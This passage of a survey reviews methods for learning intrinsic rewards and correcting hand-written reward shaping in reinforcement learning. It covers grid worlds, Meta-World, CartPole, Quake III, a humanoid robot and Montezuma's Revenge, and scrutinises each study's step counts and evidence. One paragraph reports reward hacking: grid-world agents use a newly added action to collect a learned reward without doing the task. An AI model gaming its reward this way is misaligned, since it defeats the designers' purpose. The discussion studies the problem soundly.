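LIRPG looks only one policy update ahead, and its reward network must be trained from scratch for every new agent. Researchers can instead learn the reward over many agents. Each agent starts with random weights and trains for a fixed period, called its lifetime. The researchers then discard the agent but keep the reward network, which they eventually give to new agents. This approach uses the optimal reward framework from the Hungry-Thirsty search, but replaces the exhaustive search with gradient steps or reinforcement learning.

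### Scoring a reward by a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, tested this idea in small grid worlds. The group included all three researchers behind LIRPG. They chose the reward parameters $\eta$ to maximise

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\, M}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t\, r^{\text{task}}_{t+1} \Big] \Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a random set of starting weights, $M$ is a task drawn at random from a family of tasks, and $L$ is the number of steps in a lifetime. The sum continues across episodes, so a reward can score well by making the agent give up some return now to earn more in later episodes.

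One of their tasks, Random ABC, shows why this matters. Three objects lie in a 5-by-5 room, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. Each lifetime has 50 episodes and its own object values. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Going to A earns 0 on average, so an objective that counts only the current episode discourages trying A. But an agent that has tried both can keep returning to the better one, which is worth about 0.40 per episode. The agent gives up 0.25 on average in the episode when it tries A, then gains about 0.15 in every later episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent that tries A, then C, and then stays with the better one earns about 19.3 over its lifetime, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

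### A reward with a memory

The agent's policy can't carry out this plan alone because it has no memory of earlier episodes, so Zheng and colleagues put the memory in the reward network. This network is an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a running summary of it. It reads every state, action, task reward and episode ending in the agent's lifetime so far, then outputs a reward for the latest step. The same move can therefore get a high reward early in a lifetime and a low one later. The agent trains only on the network's rewards, not on the task reward.

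The reward network learns by the same chain rule as in LIRPG, but with $G^{\text{life}}_t$, the task return over the rest of the lifetime, in place of the episode return. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the algorithm goes back only five. It also estimates the return beyond these updates with a lifetime value function $V_\phi$, a second LSTM that reads the same history $\tau$:

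$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r^{\text{task}}_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

In Random ABC, the value function can learn that a history is worth more once it includes the values of both A and C. The reward network then gets credit for sending the agent to A, even if that episode ends with a loss. The method still doesn't account for how a reward changes the policy more than five updates later. It also discounts the lifetime return by 0.99 per step, so a task reward 500 steps away is weighted at less than 1% of its full value.

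The algorithm runs 64 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own task and policy. After every five policy updates, it averages the gradients from all 64 and updates the reward network once. When a lifetime ends, a new one begins with a new task and random policy weights. Zheng and colleagues made 200,000 reward network updates for each family of tasks.

### What the rewards learned to encourage

In the Empty Rooms task, the agent looks for an invisible goal in a grid of four rooms. The goal stays in the same place throughout a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged new agents to visit places they had not yet been until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or with a bonus for rarely visited states. The bonus kept drawing agents away from a goal they had already found, because its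 formula does not account for there being only one goal.

In Random ABC, the learned reward led agents to visit A and C in the first few episodes and then go to the better of the two. It penalised going to B throughout. Agents trained with it did about as well as a strategy Zheng and colleagues had written by hand.

The Key-Box task adds a key that the agent must pick up before it can open any of three boxes. The key, the boxes and the agent start each episode in random places, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible performance.

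In another version of the ABC task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current choice. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster once the values changed. The network could learn the schedule because the swap came at the same point in every lifetime, but the experiment gives no evidence that it could anticipate irregular changes.

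Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Reward networks that saw only the current step did much worse. Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return hurt performance on every task except Empty Rooms.

### Passing on a reward or a policy

Researchers who train on a whole family of tasks could transfer a policy instead of a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two that do this, RL² and MAML. RL² trains a policy with a memory that spans the whole lifetime, so it adapts to a new task without changing its weights. MAML learns starting weights from which a few ordinary updates produce a good policy.

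MAML and RL² had a head start on new tasks because their policies could already move around the grid, while an agent with a learned reward started by moving at random. That agent eventually overtook MAML and reached about the same level as RL², but RL² did better over the whole lifetime.

The ranking of the methods changed when the new agents differed from those used in training. In one Random ABC test, Zheng and colleagues swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions. RL² and MAML did poorly because they had learned which actions to take, and those actions now moved the agent the opposite way. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. It also helped agents with four extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained only with actor-critic agents.

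This is good evidence that a learned reward can work for agents other than the one it was trained with, which the hand-tuned rewards of the Hungry-Thirsty experts often failed to do. However, the tests changed only the agent and its moves, and kept the same room, objects and range of object values.

### Training the reward as an agent

In *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, Pappalardo, Ramele and Santos (2024) used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, instead of grid worlds. They trained the reward network with reinforcement learning instead of meta-gradients, treating the reward it gives the arm's policy at each step as its action.

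The procedure has two loops:

1. The inner loop creates a random policy for a randomly chosen task. The policy collects 2,000 steps, and PPO updates it using the rewards from the reward network. This happens twice, and the policy then runs for another 2,000 steps.
2. The outer loop repeats this for 30 lifetimes, then uses PPO to make the network more likely to give the rewards that were followed by good performance on the task.

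The outer loop treats the learner as a black box, an unpredictable part of the reward network's environment, so it works with almost any learner. Each PPO update here consists of 1,024 small gradient steps, and a meta-gradient would have to pass through 2,048 of them per lifetime. However, the black-box method is noisier because it has to learn by trial and error how each reward changed the policy, which a meta-gradient calculates directly.

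In the first experiments, the arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Pappalardo and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each task type on 50 variations, such as different door positions, and tested it on 50 others. The policy could not see the position of the goal. New agents had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn.

Agents trained on the sparse reward, which mainly signalled success or failure, made little or no progress. Agents trained on Meta-World's hand-designed dense rewards did better. Agents trained on the learned reward had clearly higher success rates than both groups, and did equally well on the training and test variations.

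### Dense rewards did their work earlier

During these tests, the reward network received only the sparse reward as input. But during meta-training, the outer loop scored it using dense rewards that people had written for each task type. The learned reward therefore reduces the need for hand-written rewards on later variations, but it still requires good ones for the training tasks. Pappalardo and colleagues leave meta-training with only sparse rewards to future work.

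In the comparison with dense rewards, the agents that received them started with no experience of the task type, while the reward network had been trained on thousands of earlier lifetimes. The comparison ended after 4,000 steps, so it shows that agents learn faster with the learned reward, but not that they reach a better final policy. Dense rewards usually measure progress on the task, and nobody had optimised these ones to train a policy in eight episodes.

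### How many later tasks repay the training

Suppose learning a reward takes $C$ environment steps, and a new agent needs $s_0$ steps without it and $s_1$ steps with it. The reward has repaid its cost after

$$n = \frac{C}{s_0 - s_1}$$

new agents. In the grid worlds, each change to the reward network used 64 lifetimes with five policy updates each, and each update used 4, 8 or 16 steps, depending on the task. Over 200,000 changes, this adds up to between 256 million and 1.02 billion steps. On Meta-World, each outer update used $30 \times 6{,}000 = 180{,}000$ steps. Pappalardo and colleagues stopped only after at least 200 updates without a noticeable improvement, so each reward took at least 36 million steps.

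| Task | Steps to learn the reward | Longest lifetime of a new agent | Lifetimes that use as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ABC | 256 million | 500 | 512,000 |
| ABC with swapped values | 256 million | 10,000 | 25,600 |
| Empty Rooms | 512 million | 20,000 | 25,600 |
| Key-Box | 1.02 billion | 500,000 | 2,048 |
| Meta-World, one task type | at least 36 million | 4,000 | at least 9,000 |

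The last column equals $n$ if the learned reward saves each new agent one full lifetime, but the saving could be larger. If an agent with dense rewards needed an extra 100,000 steps to catch up on Meta-World, 360 new tasks would offset 36 million steps. If it needed an extra million, 36 tasks would be enough. The experiment ended too early to show which figure is closer to the truth.

On Key-Box, agents trained with the task reward never opened a box, so $s_0$ is unknown and the formula can't be applied. It is more useful there to compare the learned reward with a small hand-designed bonus for picking up the key, which would probably take a person a few training runs to get right.

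Metoyer (2026) reports enough in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* to calculate the total number of training steps, though for a much simpler reward. That reward has twelve parameters and depends on four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box. An evolutionary search tested 120 versions on two grid-world tasks, and Metoyer retested the best three. The search and retests together took 780 training runs of 2 million steps each, or 1.56 billion steps.

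On DoorKey, one of the two search tasks, the median new agent first solved the task after 0.45 million steps with the winning reward and 0.86 million with a novelty bonus. At that rate, the search would make up for the steps it used after about 3,800 further agents. A reward that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier paper took only 0.31 million steps, so the search saves no steps on DoorKey compared with that reward. On the other search task, 8 of 20 agents succeeded with the winning reward and 1 of 20 with the hand-designed reward.

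These calculations assume that every step costs the same. If the meta-training takes place in a simulator and the later tasks on a real robot, where a step might cost 1,000 times as much, the 9,000 lifetimes for Meta-World become nine. This assumes that the learned reward still works on the real robot, which Pappalardo and colleagues did not test.

### Less help on unfamiliar tasks

Pappalardo and colleagues also trained a reward on ten types of task, including opening a door and pushing a puck, and tested it on five new types, such as opening a drawer and pulling a lever. Agents trained with this reward improved somewhat on the new types, but their success rates remained very low. A network that learned to judge each action directly, instead of giving rewards that PPO adds up over time, did slightly better on the training types but also did poorly on the new ones.

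On KeyCorridor, a task the search had not used, agents learned more with the reward from Metoyer's search than with the task reward or a novelty bonus. But only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with all 20 using the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had an advantage because, for this task, it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door. The searched reward gives agents credit for opening the first door of any kind in each episode, and KeyCorridor has several doors. Metoyer suggests that agents may use up this credit before they reach the locked door, but did not test the explanation.

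A small change to a familiar task can hurt performance even more. The searched reward gives the agent up to about 0.64 per episode for satisfying four "needs". Metoyer added an action to DoorKey that satisfies all four at once, so an agent can collect the full 0.64 on its first step without touching the key. The number of new agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4, and on average the new agents learned less than agents with no extra reward. The search could not have selected against this kind of reward hacking, because the action did not exist in the environments it used.

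### From rewards to whole learning rules

One response to poor transfer is to train on more varied tasks and learn more than the reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, which learns the rule an agent uses to update its policy and predictions after each experience. Like the lifetime reward, this rule stays fixed while new agents learn from it.

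Learning over many earlier runs requires considerably more initial training. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that one version of DiscoRL needed about 600 million steps on each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total. Gaspard tried a much smaller version, which trained for 225 million steps on sixteen small environments generated by random neural networks. On all six human-designed test tasks, the resulting rule scored above its untrained starting point but below DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015 that needs no meta-training.

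### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

In each of these experiments, people chose the family of training tasks, which determined what intrinsic rewards could be learned. On Meta-World they also supplied dense rewards for every training task, while learning the intrinsic rewards in the grid worlds required only the task reward.

Learning a reward took 36 million to 1.56 billion steps, not including those spent choosing settings such as learning rates. New agents then needed between a few hundred and about two million steps.

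Zheng and colleagues averaged their results over 30 seeds, while Pappalardo and colleagues had the resources to train each reward network only three times. Using few seeds during a search can also give a reward too high a score. The best reward from Metoyer's evolutionary search scored 0.69 with three seeds per task but 0.60 with ten new ones. An equally long random search found a reward that did about as well on the two tasks used in the search.

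The rewards failed mainly when conditions differed from those in training. They still worked with new goal positions and new kinds of learner, but they helped little on new types of task, and a single new action made a useful reward harmful.

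## Correcting a hand-written reward for CartPole, Quake III and a humanoid robot

The methods in the last two sections learn an intrinsic reward with little advice from people. Often, though, people have a hint about how to do a task but don't know how much weight it deserves, or whether it is right. An algorithm can use such a hint and learn how much weight to give it. Researchers have tried this on CartPole (a balancing task), Quake III (a team shooting game) and a walking humanoid robot.

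### A learned weight for a hint

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a shaping reward $f(s,a)$ that a person has written and multiply it by a learned weight:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + z_\eta(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

A small neural network with parameters $\eta$ computes the weight $z_\eta$, which can vary by state and action. A weight of 1 applies the hint as written, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. The policy learns from the total reward, while the network learns from the task reward alone.

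Hu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating the gradient for $\eta$. One differentiates through a single policy update, as LIRPG does. Another also carries forward the effects of earlier updates. The third gives the policy the weights as an extra input, much as CLN does.

The single-update version replaces $\lambda\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta$ in LIRPG's formula with $f\,\nabla_\eta z_\eta$, so every term is multiplied by the hint $f$. Where the hint is zero, changing its weight $z_\eta$ has no effect. The algorithm can therefore strengthen, ignore or reverse the person's hints, but it cannot add hints where the person gave none.

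### CartPole with good and bad advice

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Hu and colleagues used a sparse task reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and ended episodes after 200 steps. Their helpful hint added 0.1 to the reward when the agent pushed towards the side on which the pole was leaning, which straightens it. Their harmful hint subtracted 0.1 for the same push. They trained PPO agents for 1.2 million steps, with 20 runs per method, and started all weights on the hints at 1.

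When the agent could choose only between two pushes, plain PPO balanced the pole for about 170 steps. Every method that used the helpful hint came close to 200 steps, including one that added the hint to the task reward. Learning the weights made little difference here because the hint was already good.

Adding the harmful hint unchanged kept scores low throughout training. In a version where the agent also chose how hard to push, the two meta-gradient methods still reached about 180 steps, close to plain PPO, and the method with the extra policy input reached 130. Their weights had become negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a reward.

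Hu and colleagues then trained new agents with the finished weights. These agents learned faster than the first ones and ended up performing better than plain PPO. This is good evidence that the reward itself had improved, which the CLN experiments in the Atari and MuJoCo section did not establish.

When the hint was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the agent learned faster and better with a single weight for the whole task than with any other method. Weights that varied between states worked best only when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other way.

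The test with harmful advice was also easier than it looks. Hu and colleagues set the learning rate of the weights 50 times higher for the harmful and random hints than for the helpful one, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. PPO updated its networks only every 20,000 steps, so a weight had 60 rounds of updates to fall from 1 to below 0. A designer who doesn't know whether a hint is harmful can't choose the learning rate this way.

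The number of environment steps is also uncertain. After each policy update, the algorithm runs the new policy in the original task to collect a second batch of data for updating the weights. Hu and colleagues do not say whether their count of 1.2 million steps includes these batches. If the count excludes them and both batches are the same size, the weighted methods used twice as many steps as plain PPO.

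Another test, on five MuJoCo robots, used a hand-written reward for low torque, which can conflict with moving well. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods clearly beat all the others. The robot's torque first fell and then rose again during training, so the agent had followed the hand-written reward before the weights began to counteract it.

### Differentiating a fully trained policy

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* gives the algorithm more freedom. Its method, BARFI, trains the policy on

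$$r_{\text{total}} = w_1(s) + w_2(s)\, r_{\text{task}} + w_3(s)\, f(s,a)$$

BARFI can therefore rescale the task reward and, through $w_1$, add reward in states where the hint gives none. It also learns the discount factor used in training, and its outer objective slightly penalises high values. With a low discount factor, a reward produces a good policy only if it indicates the right action almost immediately, so the penalty favours informative rewards over the trivial solution of ignoring the hint.

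BARFI also uses a different gradient. It assumes that the policy has finished training on the current reward, so that the policy's own gradient $\Delta(\theta, \eta)$ is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy must shift just enough to bring this gradient back to zero, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \eta}$$

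For example, suppose the policy has one weight and $\Delta = \eta - 2\theta$. Training stops at $\theta = \eta/2$, so raising $\eta$ by 1 raises the final weight by 0.5, and the formula gives the same answer. Differentiating through a single update with a step size of 0.1 would give only 0.1.

For a neural network, the inverse takes too much computation to find directly, so BARFI approximates it with a series. In the example, the series is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots)$, which adds up to 0.5. Its first term is the single-update answer. BARFI's experiments used six terms, which would give 0.37 here, so the approximation can still miss part of the long-term effect.

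The method also needs a penalty on large policy weights. Without one, a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

In BARFI's CartPole tests, the hint gave a reward of 5 for each action that matched a good hand-built controller and −1 for any other action. The harmful hint reversed these signs. An agent could balance the pole for at most 500 steps.

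| Use of the hint | Helpful hint | Harmful hint |
|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 |
| Added unchanged | 499 | 9 |
| Used as a potential that depends on the action | 9 | 500 |

BARFI lost about 12 steps when the hint was good and avoided a complete failure when it was bad. The poor result for potential-based shaping in the last row doesn't apply to its standard form, because the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. In this comparison the potential also depended on the action, so the shaping rewards from that action onward added up to minus the hint for that action, apart from a final term. This reversed each hint, so an agent lost 5 for copying the good controller and gained 1 for any other action.

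BARFI also corrected a version of the mistake that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. In a grid world with 100 points for reaching the goal, a bonus of 50 for entering the central square made an ordinary agent return to that square repeatedly. BARFI learned to penalise the square. On HalfCheetah, agents using BARFI still learned when the researchers quadrupled the penalty for effort, while agents that used the reward as written made no progress.

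BARFI retrains the policy on stored episodes after each change to the reward, so its inner loop needs no new environment steps. But it requires a lot of computation. The experiments took 15 to 16 CPU-years, even though most of the tasks were small.

### When the gradient leads to poor weights

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, showed why following the gradient may not be enough. They trained Walker2d policies on about 100 random weightings of three hand-written reward terms and found many local peaks in the scores. In a harder version of CartPole, where the cart also had to move to the right, gradient updates reached a 30% success rate. Resetting the weights after every five updates raised this to 50%, about as good as the best weights from a grid search.

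Their method, MORSE, follows BARFI's gradient until progress stalls. It may then restart the policy with weights unlike any it has tried, and is more likely to do so when the success rate is low. People supply the reward terms and a test of success. On eight simulated robot tasks, with eight seeds each, MORSE did better than the gradient alone and about as well as expert-tuned weights.

However, the experts' weights also helped define success. Xie and colleagues trained a policy with those weights and used its measured behaviour to set limits on quantities such as torque. For the MuJoCo tasks, they chose limits that this policy met in over 90% of episodes. On a new task, people would have to set the limits without such a policy to measure.

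### Evolving rewards for game events in Quake III

An algorithm can also adjust reward weights without a gradient. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. In each game, two teams try to steal each other's flag on a new random map, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Winning is a very sparse reward because it comes only after thousands of actions.

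The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. These points give some guidance but do not measure how much each event contributes to winning. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for these events and let the tables evolve.

They trained 30 agents at the same time, in matches with and against each other. Periodically, the algorithm replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and made small random changes to the copies' event rewards and learning settings. Each agent learned from its own event rewards, but the algorithm selected agents for winning matches, so it would replace agents whose event rewards led them to chase points without winning.

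A copy inherits a trained policy, so unlike in the Hungry-Thirsty search, a new table does not require a new training run. The drawback is that an agent's skill reflects every table its ancestors learned from. The surviving tables suit the later stages of training and may not suit an untrained agent.

In a tournament on maps that neither side had seen, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of experienced human players. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for 12 hours and still won only 25% of games. The agents hit opponents with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for the humans, and reacted about twice as fast. They won more often than humans even after Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their accuracy to a similar level.

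Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The best agents with a hand-tuned reward stopped improving before reaching the level of strong human players. These results do not show how much the evolved rewards contributed to the winning agents' success, because those agents also had a different network, with a memory and two time scales, and learning settings that evolved along with the rewards.

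Jaderberg and colleagues describe changes inside an agent's network at around 200,000 games of training, which would take almost two years to play one after another. If all 30 agents played that many, the population accumulated 57 years of experience. All of this experience counts toward the play the method requires, since the algorithm needs the whole population to rank the event rewards.

### Reward formulas for language-model agents

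*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also searches without differentiating through training, but it trains the small language model that proposes rewards. People write a few simple scores, such as whether the agent completed its task and how sound its steps were in each third of the attempt, and the language model combines them into a formula. Each formula serves as the reward for training a separate agent, and that agent's success on held-out problems becomes the language model's reward.

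In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Cheng and colleagues tested agents on two kinds of task that were not in training. Agents rewarded only for success completed 29.7% of them, and agents rewarded with the plain average of the scores completed 30.5%. Agents rewarded with the formula found by the search completed 65.0%, compared with 56.3% for the best published hand-designed reward.

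Cheng and colleagues report that the search used 16 rounds of eight agents, or 128 training runs of 40 epochs each, before a final run of 100 epochs. They also compared proposers on school mathematics problems, giving each the same budget. The final agents scored 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% with the language model GPT-4o as an untrained proposer, and 76.5% with random formulas.

The proposer seems to learn mainly which formulas to avoid. In one run, the average score of its formulas rose from 0.44 to 0.87 in three updates because it stopped writing formulas that crashed or penalised success. It wrote one formula three times in the same round, and the three agents trained on it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. A difference of less than 0.018 between two formulas could therefore be due to chance.

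### A humanoid's learned reward and its hand-written prior

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, applied reward learning to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and has 29 motorised joints. Like most walking robots, it usually learns from a weighted sum of many hand-written terms rewarding it for matching a commanded speed, keeping its balance, moving smoothly and safely, and walking with a humanlike gait.

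Lu and colleagues call this hand-written sum the prior. The policy does not train on it directly but on the output of a reward network with parameters $\eta$. The network does not have to combine the prior's terms and can give any reward to any state and action. Its outer objective keeps it close to the prior:

$$J_{\text{outer}} = J_{\text{prior}}(\theta') - \kappa\,\big(1 - \cos(A_\eta, A_{\text{prior}})\big)$$

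The first part is the return that the updated policy $\theta'$ earns under the prior, and the second is the penalty for straying from the prior. $A$ is the advantage of an action, or how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. Lu and colleagues compute it once with the learned reward and once with the prior, and the cosine measures how similar the two sets of advantages are.

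Suppose three actions have advantages of 1, 0 and −1 under the prior. If the learned reward gives them advantages of 2, 0 and −2, the cosine is 1 and there is no penalty. With 1, −1 and 0 the penalty is $0.5\kappa$, and with −1, 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum of $2\kappa$. The network can therefore change the scale of the reward without penalty. It can also add any potential-based shaping reward, because such a reward leaves the advantages of a given policy unchanged. The penalty applies only when the network changes the relative advantages of the actions. The coefficient $\kappa$ starts high and falls during training, so the network can gradually move further from the prior.

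The gradient comes from a single policy update, as in LIRPG. Its derivation assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not strictly cover the G1, whose policy chooses target positions for 29 joints from a continuous range.

The reward network can use information that the real robot lacks, because it is needed only during training. The policy receives 103 numbers, including joint positions, joint speeds and its last action. The reward network also receives a map of ground heights around the robot. The map can't have helped much in these experiments, since the robot trained on flat ground.

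Both parts of the outer objective depend on the prior. In the CartPole tests, the task reward was separate from the hint, so it could show that the hint was harmful. Here the prior is both the hint and the standard for evaluating the result. There is no independent measure, such as distance walked without falling, so the method can't detect that the prior is wrong. It can help a robot do well by the prior sooner, but if the prior rewards the wrong gait, the learned reward will tend to reward it too.

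### Four MuJoCo robots and three other rewards

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They trained agents with PPO and with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and ran each combination five times. They compared the learned reward with the original MuJoCo reward and two other methods.

One of these, LIRBO, is the method with a best-response network called CLN in the Atari and MuJoCo section. The other, SASR, estimates how often the agent has gone on to succeed after visiting states like the current one. It represents this success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. The curve's standard deviation is about 0.22 after one success and one failure, and about 0.035 after 100 of each. SASR draws rewards from this distribution, so they vary widely at first, which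 encourages exploration, and later settle near the estimated success rate.

All four robots learned faster and reached higher final scores with the learned reward, under both algorithms. The gains were largest on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and final scores also varied less between runs. LIRBO and SASR did about equally well overall, though SASR did better with PPO.

Lu and colleagues plot the results as curves of "average reward" without specifying which reward they mean. They probably mean the original MuJoCo reward, which would make the comparison fair. If each curve instead shows the reward its own agent trained on, the curves cannot be compared.

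SASR was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for sparse-reward tasks in which an attempt clearly succeeds or fails, while HalfCheetah has no goal to reach and gives a reward at every step. The comparison therefore shows little about how the two methods would rank on a sparse-reward task.

The curves are plotted against training steps. The reward network learns from the same stored steps as the policy, so the outer loop adds no environment steps beyond those plotted. It does add computation for the reward network and a second set of advantages. The step count also excludes the work people had already put into creating and tuning the prior.

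### The simulated G1 against its manufacturer's reward

Lu and colleagues ran the main simulation in Isaac Lab, which can simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They trained PPO in 4,096 copies of the G1's environment and compared their learned reward with the baseline reward that Unitree provides for the robot.

After 500 training iterations, neither robot could walk. After 1,000, the robot with the learned reward stepped forward in a coordinated way, while the one with Unitree's reward still had trouble starting to walk and keeping its balance. The robot with Unitree's reward eventually walked fairly upright too, so the clearest advantage of the learned reward is faster learning.

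Lu and colleagues also compared the robots on 12 components of the manufacturer's hand-written reward, such as speed tracking, balance and joint safety. The robot trained with the learned reward kept its height and orientation steadier, stayed within its joint limits better and had a smoother, more symmetrical gait. Better results on the manufacturer's own criteria are stronger evidence for the learned reward than a high score on that learned reward would be, but they don't show that the 12 components describe good walking.

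They then varied the starting value of $\kappa$.

| Starting value of $\kappa$ | Reward after 1,000 training steps | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 103.6 | 123.6 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 122.3 |
| 5 | 47.1 | 124.0 |

The final result hardly depended on $\kappa$, but early progress did. The robot learned fastest when the penalty held the learned reward closest to the prior. This is surprising, because training on the prior itself was slow. It suggests that the network helped less by changing which behaviour was rewarded than by rewarding the same behaviour in a form that PPO could learn from more easily, for example sooner or on a better scale. Rescaling the prior or adding a good potential might have worked just as well, but Lu and colleagues tested neither. They also don't report a score for Unitree's reward in this comparison or the number of runs.

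The number of environment steps is hard to determine. If each copy contributed one step per iteration, 1,000 iterations would use 4.1 million steps. Lu and colleagues list a buffer of 2,048 steps. If this applies to each copy, the total would be 8.4 billion.

### Walking on a real floor

Lu and colleagues first ran the finished policy in MuJoCo, which simulates contact with the ground differently from Isaac Lab. The simulated robot still walked smoothly, so the policy did not depend on the quirks of one simulator. They then ran the policy on a real G1 robot without further training.

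The robot walked on a flat rubber floor, over scattered rubbish and across crawl pads. It had trained only on flat ground, so the rubbish and crawl pads were new to it. Lu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot crossed the surface without falling. The success rate was 100% in simulation and 90% on the real robot, and they blame the failures on hardware.

They do not report how many trials they ran. Nine successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and almost 100%. According to the text, the robot also showed "no signs of falling" throughout the trials, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% failure rate when failing means falling.

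They report no success rate for a policy trained on Unitree's reward either. The trials show that a policy trained on a learned reward can walk on a real robot, but not that it falls less often than one trained on Unitree's.

Lu and colleagues do compare energy use. An estimate based on torque fell from 0.1102 to 0.0967, and a measure that also includes joint speeds and accelerations fell from 0.1284 to 0.1123, both reductions of about 12%. These are the most independent measures in the study because neither is simply a score on one of the rewards, but they are single figures with no indication of how much they vary between trials.

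### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

All these methods rely on reward terms or events that people chose. Most also have a separate measure of success, such as keeping the pole up or winning the match, which can reveal that a hint is bad. The G1 study had only its prior, so it depended most on good hand-written terms.

The number of environment steps depends mainly on how the algorithm tests a change in the reward. BARFI and the G1 method reuse stored data, so they add few or no steps. Quake III needed 30 agents, and the search for reward formulas needed 40 to 128 training runs. MORSE completes its whole search in one run, which takes less than 1.5 hours on one graphics card. None of these figures includes the steps people used to write and test the original terms.

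The CartPole tests with learned weights used 20 runs, and the MuJoCo comparisons used between 5 and 15. The number of trials on the real G1, where reliability matters most, is unknown.

Learned weights fail when the search settles on a poor combination or changes the reward at the wrong pace. BARFI is sensitive to the learning rates of both its policy and its reward. MORSE discards good weights before the policy can learn from them if it jumps too often, and tries too few combinations if it jumps too rarely.

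## Montezuma's Revenge and other tasks with almost no reward

The methods in the last three sections adjust a reward according to the task return, so they can't learn anything until the agent earns some task reward. An agent balancing a pole soon gets feedback, but in some video games an untrained agent can play for hours without scoring a point. For such games, researchers have relied mainly on novelty bonuses, which an agent can compute before it earns any task reward.

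### Nothing to learn from

While every episode scores zero, LIRPG's reward network does not improve, and the policy trains on whatever rewards the untrained network happens to produce.

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) raises this objection to LIRPG and to SORS, which learns from ranked episodes.

The standard test for this problem is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid, with keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. The first points come from a key in the starting room. To reach the key, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder. DQN still scored zero after 200 million frames.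 Agents usually choose one action every four frames, so this is 50 million environment steps.

Researchers disagree about how often an agent acting at random finds the key. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) says random exploration is highly unlikely to find any reward in such games within 200 million frames. But *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At that rate, it would find the key at least 100 times in 50 million steps. The paper also notes that several agents without special exploration methods reliably score about 2,500. Getting further is harder because later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

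### A bonus from a random network

Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), measures how unfamiliar a screen is. It uses two neural networks that both start with random weights. The target network $f$ never changes, while the predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's squared error on the next screen:

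$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \|\hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

For example, suppose the target turns a new screen into the numbers 0.3 and −0.8, and the predictor outputs 0.1 and 0.2. The bonus is $0.2^2 + 1^2 = 1.04$. After the agent has seen many similar screens, the predictor might output 0.28 and −0.7, and the bonus would fall to about 0.01. The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor something to learn about each screen.

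Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each.
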